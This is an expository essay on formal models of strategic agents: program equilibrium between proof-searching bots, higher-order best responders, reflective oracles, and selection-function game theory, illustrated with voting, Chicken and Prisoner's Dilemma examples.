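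This result doesn't fit Stiennon's model. With accurate beliefs, DupocBot and CupodBot would both cooperate exactly when the opponent does, so both would be copiers. But two DupocBots cooperate, two CupodBots defect (again by Löb's theorem), and in the mixed match DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, because CupodBot can't find a proof of the defection within its limit. Stiennon assumes accurate beliefs, which rules out this kind of failure. His types also omit the agents' code, which determines whether two copiers both cooperate or both defect.

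Proof search also leaves some cases unresolved. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search with the same limit will fail, and nobody knows whether such short proofs exist.

They also study programs that don't see the opponent's code. Such a program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over a fixed, finite list of programs, and returns an action. This is close to Stiennon's agents of infinite order, except that the game's designer sets a "transparency map", which assigns a belief to each program the opponent might submit. Nobody has to solve for a consistent pair of beliefs or choose between fixed points.

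A version of DupocBot that cooperates when it assigns enough probability to provable cooperators can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one. The outcome also depends heavily on how much a program can learn about its opponent. In one set of experiments with eight programs, each cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. Mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when the map removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but full cooperation was also an equilibrium when it removed 48%.

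Language models can now write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. They then asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, o4-mini, was right 84.2% of the time. This tests code reading rather than mutual prediction, because the opponent never reacts.

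### An agent inside its own calculation

As Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge, program equilibrium does not address how the agent itself should reason. Alice and Bob do the strategic thinking from outside the programs. Stiennon's procedure also works from outside the agents when it finds a fixed point and then draws successors from it. But his higher-order agents also have to find fixed points themselves. The opponent's beliefs are partly about the result of that computation, so the agent is part of what it is trying to compute, which is a problem of embedded agency.

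Ordinary programs cannot predict each other perfectly in this case. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why using Matching Pennies. Two deterministic programs that read each other's code and predict each other correctly would have to settle on a pair of definite actions, but the game has no stable pair.

One remedy is a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "does this program return 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability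 exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

An agent can use the oracle to compare two actions. In Matching Pennies, Even in effect asks whether Odd is more likely than not to show heads, and Odd asks the same about Even. The only consistent answers are random, with yes and no equally likely, and they produce the game's equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who maximise expected payoff in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. The agents need no list of players, because an opponent is another program in the environment.

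In Stiennon's framework, such an oracle would supply the fixed points and choose among them, so he would no longer need to take the worst case. However, the theorem is about agents that take their opponents' behaviour as given, which corresponds to his order 1, so it doesn't show what order-2 agents with an oracle would achieve.

Agents would also need a way to obtain the oracle. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answers until they are right, though it may never know that it has finished. The paper describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. That assumption is essential in Chicken, because two drivers with different oracles could each learn that the other will swerve, then both drive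 straight and crash.

A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome. Appel came to doubt that it is the ideal solution for equals, because its choice depends on each agent's utility function, and the mathematics doesn't require an agent's utility function to have any relation to its strategy. For example, suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each copy the other's move. With the usual payoffs, the oracle would select mutual cooperation. If the sign of every payoff were reversed, it would have to reject mutual cooperation, even though both strategies would be unchanged.

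Appel concludes that an agent should be just its strategy. Stiennon's definition already satisfies this, because his agents are functions, and payoffs enter only when someone evaluates the result or defines a particular agent, such as the best responder.

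## How to model an agent by a selection function

For Hedges, Oliva and their co-authors, an opponent matters only through its effect on the outcomes of the agent's own options.

### Options, outcomes and contexts

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, set out the definitions. Building a model takes four steps:

1. List the agent's options. Call this set X.
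2. List the possible outcomes. Call this set R. Outcomes can be numbers, but they can also be election winners or states of the world.
3. Write down the context, a function p: X → R that gives the outcome of each option.
4. Choose a selection function ε, which takes any context and returns a set of options. The agent might choose any option in ε(p).

Suppose a diner can order wine a, b or c, at prices of 20, 30 and 50, and the outcome is the price. Argmax returns c. A satisficer accepts any option at least as good as a fixed anchor option, so if the anchor is b, it returns b and c. Hedges and colleagues also consider a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine, which here is b.

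No fixed ranking of prices explains the last rule. If the price of wine a rises to 80, the rule returns c, so the diner chooses to pay 50 rather than 30. Before the rise, the diner chose 30 over 50.

Selection functions can also represent incomplete preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B but cannot compare C with either, and accepts an option unless they prefer another available one. This person accepts A and C when all three are available, and accepts both B and C when those are the only options. Maximizing a single utility function can't produce both results, because the first requires A and C to have equal utility and B to have less, while the second requires B and C to have equal utility.

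The fixed-point rule applies when options and outcomes come from the same set. In an election, for example, a voter's options are the candidates and the outcome is the winning candidate. The rule returns every option x for which p(x) = x, which here means every candidate who would win if the voter voted for them. If there is no such candidate, it returns all the options.

Nardo calls a context a "task" and a selection function an "optimiser". *Game theory without argmax part 1* points out that an optimiser lists what an agent might do without giving probabilities. If the optimiser returns the empty set, any choice the agent makes refutes the model. An optimiser that never returns the empty set is called total.

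### Why acceptable outcomes are not enough

One could instead describe an agent by the outcomes it finds acceptable. Hedges and colleagues use the term "quantifier" for a function that takes a context and returns a set of outcomes. Every selection function has a matching quantifier, which returns the outcomes of the options that the selection function picks. For argmax, the quantifier is max.

A quantifier returns an outcome without specifying which option produced it. Suppose two of three judges have voted for A, so A wins whatever the third judge does. If the third judge wants to vote for the winner, the fixed-point rule requires a vote for A. The matching quantifier returns the outcome A, but a vote for B also leads to that outcome, so it satisfies the quantifier even though B loses.

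Hedges and colleagues call a selection function "closed" if, whenever it selects an option, it also selects every other option with the same outcome. They prove that closed selection functions give the same equilibria as their quantifiers. Argmax is closed, so the two definitions of equilibrium agree in ordinary game theory.

The main example is a version of John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which three judges each vote for A or B and the majority wins. For a profile of votes such as AAB, each judge's context is how the winner depends on that judge's vote when the other two votes stay fixed. The profile is a selection equilibrium if, given these contexts, every judge's selection function accepts that judge's vote. It is a quantifier equilibrium if every judge's quantifier accepts the winner.

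Suppose each of the three judges' only goal is to vote for the winner. If the other two disagree, a judge's own vote decides the result, so either vote will match it. If the other two agree, the judge has to vote with them to match the result. In AAB, judge 3 has voted for the loser, so AAB is not a selection equilibrium. But A is an acceptable outcome under all three quantifiers, so AAB is a quantifier equilibrium.

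The table also covers a second contest, in which judge 1 wants A to win and the other two want to vote for the winner:

| Votes | Winner | Three followers: quantifier | Three followers: selection | One prefers A: quantifier | One prefers A: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AAB | A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ABA | A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ABB | B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
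| BAA | A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| BAB | B | Yes | No | No | No |
| BBA | B | Yes | No | No | No |
| BBB | B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8** | **2** | **6** | **4** |

With three followers, every combination of votes is an equilibrium under the quantifiers, but only the two unanimous votes are equilibria under the selection functions. Hedges and colleagues hadn't expected the two kinds of equilibrium to differ, and noticed only when a program they had written listed the equilibria of their examples.

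Hedges and colleagues call the selection equilibria BAA and BBB implausible. In both, judge 1 prefers A but votes for B. This is still an equilibrium because judge 1's vote alone can't change the result. Ordinary Nash equilibrium allows the same kind of pointless vote, so the problem isn't specific to selection functions.

### Nardo's optimisers

Nardo chooses R so that preferences are part of the agent rather than the task. Suppose we know that a robot maximises something, but not whether it wants paperclips or happy humans. In the usual model the outcomes are payoffs, so we don't know what task the robot faces. Nardo instead takes the outcomes to be future states of the world. We can then work out the task by studying the robot's surroundings, but we still don't know the optimiser.

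Both models predict the same choices. Nardo favours putting preferences in the agent partly because we can then study the agent and the task separately, for example by putting the same robot in different surroundings and watching what it does. On this view, whether an agent has a utility function is something we discover. An optimiser has one if there is some function v such that, in every task u, the optimiser picks exactly the options x that maximise v(u(x)).

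Nardo's sequence of posts, *Game Theory without Argmax*, also combines two optimisers into one. The combination takes a game, which is a function from pairs of options to outcomes, and returns the set of pairs in which each optimiser selects its own option when the other option is held fixed. These pairs are the selection equilibria. Since the combination is itself an optimiser, it can serve as a single player in a larger game.

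The combination of two selection functions may lack properties that both functions have. In Matching Pennies, argmax always returns an option for each player, but the combination returns no pair of options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it returns only mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

Another of Nardo's examples involves two children, Angelica and Tommy, who each have a cookie. If Angelica is awake while Tommy sleeps, she steals his cookie. If Tommy is awake while Angelica sleeps, he gets them both into trouble. If both are awake or both are asleep, they each keep their cookie. Both being awake is an equilibrium, but both being asleep is not, because Angelica would gain by waking up. The outcome is the same in both cases, so no quantifier can describe the pair, which is a good reason to define agents by the options they accept.

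### What utility functions can reproduce

A commenter on Nardo's first post objected that agents maximising a suitable utility function can already behave in most of these ways, and asked why AI safety needs the extra generality.

The commenter also disputed Nardo's argument about embedded agency. Nardo had argued that an agent with finite machinery can store a finite table of options and world states, but can't store arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The commenter replied that a utility function over finitely many world states needs only finitely many values, which take finitely many bits.

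The commenter is right, and a utility function can even take fewer bits to describe than a selection function. With ten options and ten outcomes, there are ten billion possible contexts. An arbitrary selection function needs ten bits per context to mark which options it accepts, for a total of 100 billion bits. Ranking ten outcomes takes about 40 bits. A selection function is compact only if a short program can compute it, as with argmax or the fixed-point rule.

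A theorem by Hedges and colleagues makes the broader objection precise. Any game whose players have total selection functions can be converted into one where, in each profile, a player gets a payoff of 1 if their selection function accepts their option and 0 if it doesn't. Hedges and colleagues call this "compiling" the game. Leaving randomisation aside, the Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the original.

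To prove this, suppose first that everyone gets 1. Nobody can do better, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose some player gets 0. Because their selection function is total, it accepts a different option. Switching to that option doesn't change the player's context, which depends only on the other players' choices, so the switch raises their payoff to 1. The original profile was therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

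This construction requires each selection function to be total, meaning that it never returns the empty set. If one did, its player would get 0 from every option and have no reason to switch. The compiled game could then have a Nash equilibrium that the original game lacks.

Compiling also makes randomisation possible again. Matching Pennies becomes a game in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, with the usual equilibrium in which each player shows heads half the time.

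But the compiled payoffs depend on the rules of the game. With three followers and majority voting, the payoffs for ABB are 0, 1 and 1. If B needs all three votes to win, A wins and the payoffs become 1, 0 and 0. Changing the voting rule means recomputing the whole table, but the fixed-point rule stays the same.

Compiling also discards how much the players like each outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, argmax always selects defection and never cooperation, so the compiled payoffs are 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Under these payoffs, mutual defection is better for both players than mutual cooperation, so they can't be used to answer Stiennon's question of when agents reach a Pareto-optimal outcome.

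Sometimes a single utility function works for every game. Hedges and colleagues present the beauty contest as a case with no such function, which is true only if the outcome is just the winner. If the outcome also includes the judge's own vote, we can assign a utility of 1 to voting for the winner and 0 to voting for the loser. Maximising this gives the fixed-point rule under any voting system. If no vote would match the winner, every vote has utility 0, so the judge accepts them all.

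The same trick fails for an agent that chooses the second most expensive wine. When wine a costs 20, b at 30 must have a higher utility than c at 50. When a costs 80, c must have the higher utility, although neither b nor c has changed. The utility function would have to depend on the whole menu. So the commenter's "most" seems about right, since utility maximisation is enough to model the beauty contest but not every selection function.

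### Putting the opponent's reaction into the context

Neither Stiennon nor Nardo connects the two theories, but their definitions can be combined. Stiennon's best responder of order 1 applies argmax to the context c ↦ u(c, d₀), where d₀ is what it expects the opponent to do. His order-2 optimiser applies argmax to c ↦ u(c, d₁(c)), where d₁(c) is the opponent's reaction to c. The two agents differ only in the context, and a satisficer or any other selection function could replace argmax.

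Nardo's sequence describes this difference with a deviation map, which gives the profile that would result from each option a player might switch to. The usual map changes only that player's option. Nardo speculates that other maps could represent other decision theories. For two exact copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the map could change both players' options together. Each copy then compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

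For Stiennon's order-2 optimiser, the map takes each option c to the pair (c, d₁(c)). Suppose driver 1 in Chicken uses this map and driver 2 is an ordinary best responder. Driver 1's payoffs are:

| Driver 1's option | If driver 2 always swerves | If driver 2 always goes straight | If driver 2 reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Straight | 1 | −10 | 1 |

Driver 1 uses the last column and goes straight, so driver 2 swerves. If both drivers used the usual map, there would also be an equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves.

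The result depends on the selection function as well as the context. If driver 1 is a satisficer whose anchor is "swerve", it accepts both options, because going straight yields more than −1. Driver 1 might then swerve, in which case driver 2 would go straight.

The two theories differ on the case where two drivers, like Appel's two planners, each count on the other to react, and they crash. The crash is a solution under Nardo's definition, since each driver accepts its own option. Stiennon's model excludes it because his agents have accurate beliefs.

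One could add an accuracy condition to Nardo's definition by requiring each player's deviation map to take the option they actually choose to the profile that actually occurs. The usual map always meets this condition. Neither driver's map meets it in the crash, so a game between two drivers who each count on the other to react would have no solution.

### Programmable rules and near-optimal choices

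Contexts that include a reaction also arise in programming. In *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)*, Plotkin and Xie (2025) designed a language in which a program can stop at a choice and compute the loss each option would lead to if the program continued. This function from options to losses is a context, and the programmer writes the rule that uses it to choose an option. An earlier language by Abadi and Plotkin always made the optimal choice.

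In one of their examples, player A picks a row and wants a high number, and then player B picks a column and wants a low one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 5 | 3 |
| **Right** | 2 | 9 |

The program evaluates a row by continuing through B's choice, so A's context assigns 3 to the left row and 2 to the right one. A picks left, B picks right, and the result is 3. If each player took the other's choice as given, no cell would be stable, and Nardo's combination would return nothing.

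Plotkin and Xie also program a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the losses are years in prison. Both prisoners start silent, and the rule lets one prisoner at a time switch if this shortens their own sentence. The program stops when both are defecting. They note that a rule minimising the total sentence would keep both silent. In Matching Pennies, the one-at-a-time rule would loop forever.

A tiny change in payoffs can reverse argmax's choice. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) relaxes every selection function in the same way. The relaxed version accepts an option if the original would accept it in some context whose payoffs differ from the real ones by at most ε. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9, and ε is 0.5. Relaxed argmax accepts both, because lowering the 10 by 0.5 and raising the 9 by 0.5 makes them equal.

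When players with finitely many options move simultaneously, Ghani proves that combining the players and then relaxing the result is equivalent to relaxing each player and then combining them, so one can approximate a large game one player at a time. For games played in sequence, Ghani proves only that an approximate solution of the whole game consists of approximate solutions of its parts, so approximate solutions of the parts may not combine into an approximate solution of the whole.

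Relaxing argmax changes the earlier analysis of commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An opponent who faces the 51% rule gets 1.02 from full cooperation and 1 from full defection. If ε is 0.01, the opponent accepts any payoff within 0.02 of the best, so it may defect completely. The committed player then gets 1 instead of 2.49.

Committing to 60% is safer. The opponent now loses more than 0.02 unless it cooperates at least 90% of the time, so the committed player is guaranteed 2.26. This guarantee is highest when the player commits to about 62%, whereas there was no best fraction to commit to against an exact optimiser.
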